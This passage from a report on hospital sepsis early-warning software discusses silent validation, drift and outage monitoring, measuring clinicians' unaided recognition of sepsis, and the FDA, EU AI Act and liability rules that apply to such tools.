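A silent test needs enough septic patients to estimate the system's sensitivity precisely. Bayesian Health's validation study had 233 septic encounters among 7,732, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points. A hospital where sepsis is about as common would need a similar number of encounters. Physicians should then judge from the records who had sepsis, so that the count includes patients nobody suspected of having it.

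The hospital should also check the model's accuracy in each department, because a good overall result could hide poor alerts on the wards. About 72% of septic patients at Emory developed sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and Wong and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for emergency departments and wards. They found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity alone made the model more or less accurate, but a hospital with different patients should check this itself.

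According to the FDA summary, Bayesian Health has not validated its device for children, maternity patients, anyone who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or trauma patients who are not yet stable. A hospital that uses the device needs another way to screen these patients.

The silent results also show how much work each threshold would create. Based on the rates Wong and colleagues report, catching 60% of septic patients meant flagging about 190 of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan but about 50 at MetroHealth. A hospital can estimate how many patients its staff can examine, find the threshold that flags that many, and see how many septic patients the system would miss. If that is too many, the hospital needs more staff or better software.

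### Drift and missed cases

A system's accuracy can change even if nobody alters the software. The hospital may admit older patients, the laboratory may change a test, or nurses may record breathing rates less often. Researchers call this drift. Clinicians can also cause drift by changing how they work in response to the alerts, and Wong and colleagues say this problem has no standard solution. For example, if a correct alert leads to treatment so early that the patient's organs never fail, the hospital will count the alert as false.

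A change in a system's sensitivity is hard to detect from one month's data because few patients have sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 1,200 stays a month, 40 of them with sepsis, and the system normally flags 62% of the septic patients. By chance alone, that percentage could range from about 47% to 77% in a single month. The share of all stays that the system flags is much steadier. If it is normally 14%, a rise to 18% in one month is very unlikely to be chance, and the hospital should find out what changed.

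A system can flag patients at a steady rate and still flag the wrong ones, so the hospital also has to look for cases the system missed. In the Boston hospitals, only 1.5% of stays without a flag involved sepsis, so a reviewer who read 200 of those records at random would expect to find three cases. The reviewer would find more by reading the records of unflagged patients who died or went to intensive care, but the hospital needs the random sample to estimate how many cases the system misses overall.

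For each missed case, someone should ask the staff within a few days what they thought was wrong with the patient and whether the lack of an alert reassured them, because the medical record is unlikely to contain the answers.

### Outages and switching off

When a warning system breaks down, doctors see no alerts, just as they would if every patient were at low risk. The screen should therefore show when the software last calculated a score. Partial failures are harder to notice. If the software stops receiving laboratory results but still receives vital signs, it may keep producing scores from incomplete data. In the order that created its rules for sepsis software, the FDA (2024) lists missing inputs as a risk because they can delay treatment.

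An outage plan has to specify who tells the wards that the software is down, who screens the patients and how. For example, nurses could work out NEWS2 by hand each time they take vital signs and call a doctor for any score of 5 or more. Staff should rehearse the plan. When the software comes back, somebody has to check the patients who arrived during the outage, because some systems may not send alerts for thresholds that patients crossed in that time.

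The hospital should also name a clinician and a deputy who can switch the system off at any hour. It can agree on the reasons in advance, such as a failed data feed or a sudden doubling of alerts. Since staff may depend on the alerts, switching them off should automatically start the outage plan.

### Measuring unprompted recognition

To find out whether doctors' skill has declined, a hospital has to measure how soon they suspect sepsis without an alert. Reviewers can measure the time from the patient's first signs of sepsis to the first note or order that shows a clinician suspected it. The measurement will be more accurate if doctors record their own estimate of the likelihood of sepsis when they first examine a patient.

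Comparing patients without alerts before and after the launch would be unfair. Before the launch, that group includes every patient, but afterwards it includes only those the software missed, who may be the hardest to diagnose. Doctors could seem to have got worse when only the mix of patients had changed.

The silent test solves this problem, because it shows which patients the system would have flagged and when. The results might look like this invented example:

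| | Silent period | After two years of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients whose doctor suspected sepsis before the alert time | 60% | 52% |
| Unflagged patients whose doctor suspected sepsis in time | 70% | 61% |

For flagged patients in the silent period, the alert time is when the alert would have appeared. Doctors in both periods have seen no alert before that time, so the 60% and the 52% are comparable. The software and the threshold have to stay the same throughout. Busier shifts or more complex patients could still explain a drop in the percentage, so the hospital should record those too.

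### Why routine data can hide a decline

Most hospitals would try to do this with the sepsis data they already have. If those data count only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, they can hide most of a decline. In this invented example, none of the patients has an alert:

| Of 100 patients with sepsis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors suspect it in time | 80 | 65 |
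| Doctors suspect it late | 15 | 15 |
| Doctors never suspect it | 5 | 20 |
| Cases in the hospital's sepsis data | 95 | 80 |
| Timely recognition according to those data | 84% | 81% |

Timely recognition fell by 15 percentage points, but the hospital would measure a fall of only 3 because patients for whom nobody ordered cultures and antibiotics were missing from its data. The recorded number of sepsis cases also fell by about a sixth, which managers might mistake for an improvement. If some of the missing patients died, the hospital would probably attribute their deaths to heart or kidney failure.

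To avoid this, reviewers should select patients by organ failure, regardless of what their doctors ordered, and judge each record without knowing which period it came from. This will still miss some patients, because doctors who have become less watchful may also order fewer blood tests, and without those the record may not show that an organ was failing.

### How many patients a hospital needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether timely recognition has fallen from 80% to 75%. The usual formula for the number of septic patients in each period is:

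n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.75. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

That assumes patients' results are independent, but results for patients who share a doctor are correlated because some doctors recognise sepsis better than others. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per doctor and the ICC measures how similar the results are among one doctor's patients. With 20 patients per doctor and an ICC of 0.02, the hospital would need about 1,500 patients in each period.

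A hospital with 40 septic patients a month would take just over three years to reach that number. If it counted only the 38% whom a system like Boston's doesn't flag, it would take about eight years, and by then many of the doctors would have left.

Hospitals would therefore have to pool their data. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied recorded 7,401 septic encounters over periods of two to about 17 months.

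Measuring the delay in hours could require fewer patients. If recognition times had a standard deviation of four hours, about 250 patients per period would be enough to detect an average delay of one hour, before correcting for patients who share a doctor. Real recognition times are probably skewed by a few very late diagnoses, which would raise the number of patients needed.

### Testing doctors without the alerts

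Simulated cases avoid the long wait because a hospital can give the same cases to all its doctors within a month. The hospital needs two sets of equal difficulty so that doctors don't just remember the answers. Half the doctors take one set before the warning system launches and the other a year later, and the rest take them in the opposite order. Each set should include patients who don't have sepsis.

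But doctors concentrate when they know someone is testing them, so a simulation could miss a decline in everyday watchfulness. Ward data is therefore useful as well. If doctors did as well as ever on the simulated cases but took longer to suspect sepsis on the wards, inattention would be a more likely cause than lost knowledge.

An unplanned outage tests doctors on real patients without advance notice, but a hospital with 40 septic patients a month would need more than 800 days of outage to include 1,090 such patients. If the whole health record goes down, doctors also lose their test results, so any delay could be due to the missing results.

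The result also depends on which periods are compared. Suppose doctors recognised 70% of cases in time before the hospital had alerts, 85% with them and 60% during outages. The drop from 85% to 60% would mostly reflect the loss of the alerts' help. Only the drop from 70% to 60% could be a loss of skill, and part of that may be because the outages took doctors by surprise.

Planned alert-free weeks would give doctors time to adjust. Researchers could randomise which wards lose their alerts and when, and tell staff in advance. The software would keep running in silent mode while a nurse outside the ward watched the scores. If a patient showed signs of shock, the nurse would call the ward immediately. For other flagged patients, the nurse would wait a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes, and call if nobody had acted. Researchers would count each delayed call as a case the ward had not recognised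 in time.

An ethics committee would have to approve the plan, and an independent monitor should be able to stop it. Some patients would still be treated later than they otherwise would have been. The risk is easier to justify where the alerts are inaccurate or late, because patients there benefit less from them. But doctors in those hospitals are also the least likely to depend on the alerts, so a safe result there would be weak evidence of safety in hospitals with better systems.

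### What the FDA requires

The FDA created a class for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis on 2 April 2024, when it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The rule is 21 CFR 880.6316. It puts the software in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and sets seven special controls:

| Control | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Clinical testing | Test on representative patients whose data did not train the software, justify how it decided who had sepsis, and report results by site and patient group |
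| Non-clinical testing | Show how missing or slightly altered inputs affect the output |
| Software checks | Verify the software and analyse its hazards |
| Human factors | Show that the intended users can use it safely and interpret it correctly |
| Display | Present the output with the information users need to interpret it |
| Labelling | Describe the test results and the situations in which the software may do worse, and warn against using it as the sole basis for a judgement about sepsis |
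| Monitoring after launch | Track accuracy in real use, investigate changes and tell users how well the software currently performs |

The FDA lists overreliance on the device as a risk to patients. The agency's measures against this risk are human factors testing, labelling and the display. They do not include monitoring after launch, although users are likely to rely on a system more as they get used to it.

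Both authorised devices, the ImmunoScore and the Bayesian Health device cleared by the FDA on 30 April 2026, must meet these controls. Bayesian Health tested whether users understood its device and could carry out critical tasks with it. The FDA summary does not report whether any of these tests included a septic patient whom the device failed to flag. The agency could ask manufacturers for such a test, which would show before launch whether users treat a missing flag as reassurance.

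Bayesian Health also plans to monitor the device's accuracy, per encounter and per flag, and to investigate any decline. As the summary describes it, the plan covers the software's performance but not how well clinicians recognize sepsis without it.

Correcting drift may be slow. The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), shows that the review took nearly 14 months and that the agency authorised no predetermined change control plan, which would have let the manufacturer make agreed updates without a new application. Bayesian Health may therefore need a new clearance before it can significantly change the algorithm. Until then, a hospital with a drifting system might have to manage for months by adjusting how staff respond.

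Hospitals should also compare a system's marketing with its FDA clearance. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that the system flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, and that the company calls it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinical suspicion. The FDA cleared it to help detect sepsis or predict it within 24 hours, and the agency's summary gives no lead time over clinicians. The 48-hour figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how early the system flags sepsis in a typical patient.

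### Which alerts count as medical devices?

American law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must offer recommendations to a health professional without directing their judgement. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

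In guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a medical device. Such software produces a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision, and the agency thinks people in a hurry are unlikely to have time to review the reasons. At a public briefing that March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials said that urgency now counts only under the fourth criterion for exemption, which requires that staff can review the reasons for a recommendation themselves. They also said the agency will now be lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, but only if it meets all the other criteria. An urgent sepsis alert does not, so a manufacturer can't avoid regulation just by listing the reasons for each alert.

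The FDA's guidance counts errors of both commission and omission as automation bias and states that the bias increases when action is urgent. The claim is plausible for sepsis, but the FDA's source for it is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference, not research on sepsis.

The guidance is not binding, and the most widely used alerts appear to have no authorisation in this class. *FDA Product Code SAK*, an unofficial listing, includes only two devices, from Prenosis and Bayesian Health. MedTech Dive reported in 2022 that Epic's sepsis tool lacked FDA clearance. Epic told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025 health systems with 731 hospitals were using version 2. A hospital should ask its supplier whether the FDA has reviewed the exact version it is buying.

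Mirugwe argues that regulators everywhere accept evidence of a tool's accuracy before launch without requiring prospective tests in the populations that will use it. This is partly true of sepsis software. The FDA does require tests on representative patients and monitoring in real use, but its special controls don't require evidence that the alerts speed up treatment or save lives.

### The EU's AI Act

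The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias more directly, but its duties for medical devices do not apply yet. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. That covers most diagnostic and decision-support software, so it would normally include a sepsis warning system.

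These duties were due to start in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and the change took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The deadline for high-risk AI in medical devices is now 2 August 2028, while the deadline for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education is 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new dates apply to the Act's high-risk obligations, which include human oversight.

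Under Article 14, a manufacturer will have to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system will have to monitor how it works, suspend it if it seems dangerous, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

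The AI Act does not say how to measure a doctor's competence to oversee a sepsis alert. A hospital might satisfy it with a training course on the software, though one could argue that a doctor who can no longer recognise sepsis unaided isn't competent. Technical standards could settle how to measure competence, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management.

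The EU could also reduce these duties before they take effect. Taylor Wessing notes that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. Until August 2028, manufacturers still have to comply with EU device law.

### Clinical guidelines and accreditation

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guideline strongly recommends screening hospital patients for sepsis, according to Wong and colleagues. In the 2026 edition, Prescott and colleagues prefer scores such as SIRS or NEWS2, which staff can calculate on a paper chart. Their advice is therefore not by itself a reason to buy machine-learned software, and NEWS2 is a reasonable choice during an outage.

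The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up oversight of their AI tools, monitor them after launch, report safety problems and train the staff who use them. The guidance supports most of the software checks described above, but hospitals are not required to follow it.

None of these rules requires anyone to check whether clinicians can still recognise sepsis without the software. The nearest American requirement is that hospitals treating Medicare patients must have their medical staff periodically appraise its members. Hospitals could include unaided recognition of sepsis in these appraisals, but they are not required to.

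Regulators or public research funders could organise a shared study across many hospitals to provide some of the missing evidence on whether these systems weaken doctors' diagnostic skill. The FDA could require manufacturers to supply silent scores for the study, meaning risk scores that the system calculates but doesn't show to doctors. Manufacturers have little reason to look for this evidence themselves, and they rarely have data on how doctors performed before the system was introduced.

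### Who is responsible when an alert is wrong?

Doctors remain responsible for how they treat their patients, whether or not they follow an alert. The labelling that the FDA requires supports this by warning against relying on the output alone for a judgement about sepsis. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, similarly advised that doctors should be able to explain why they followed an AI system's recommendation, and should record their reasons if they departed from it.

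Recorded sepsis alerts may push doctors towards overtreatment. If a doctor dismisses an alert and the patient dies of sepsis, the record contains a timestamped warning. If the doctor follows a false alert and the antibiotics cause a bowel infection two weeks later, few people will blame the doctor. A hospital can reduce this pressure by making it quick to record a reason for dismissing an alert and by reviewing unnecessary antibiotics as seriously as missed sepsis.

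The hospital or the manufacturer may share the responsibility, depending on what went wrong. If an eight-hour mute blocked the alert for Mrs Hale's falling blood pressure, for example, the hospital would have to explain why it chose that mute. It could also be at fault if it set the threshold without testing it, knew for months that the system was drifting, or had no plan for an outage. The manufacturer could be liable if its software was defective or if the company overstated the system's accuracy.

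Courts seem to have decided few cases about sepsis alerts, and the law differs between countries and American states. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Responsibility for a gradual loss of skill is harder to assign. Doctors have a professional duty to stay competent, but a doctor who follows hospital policy and treats every flagged patient well may have no way of noticing that they have become slower to recognize sepsis without an alert. The hospital chose the system and holds the records that could reveal the change, so it should make a named person responsible for measuring this skill and give them the time and money to have records reviewed.
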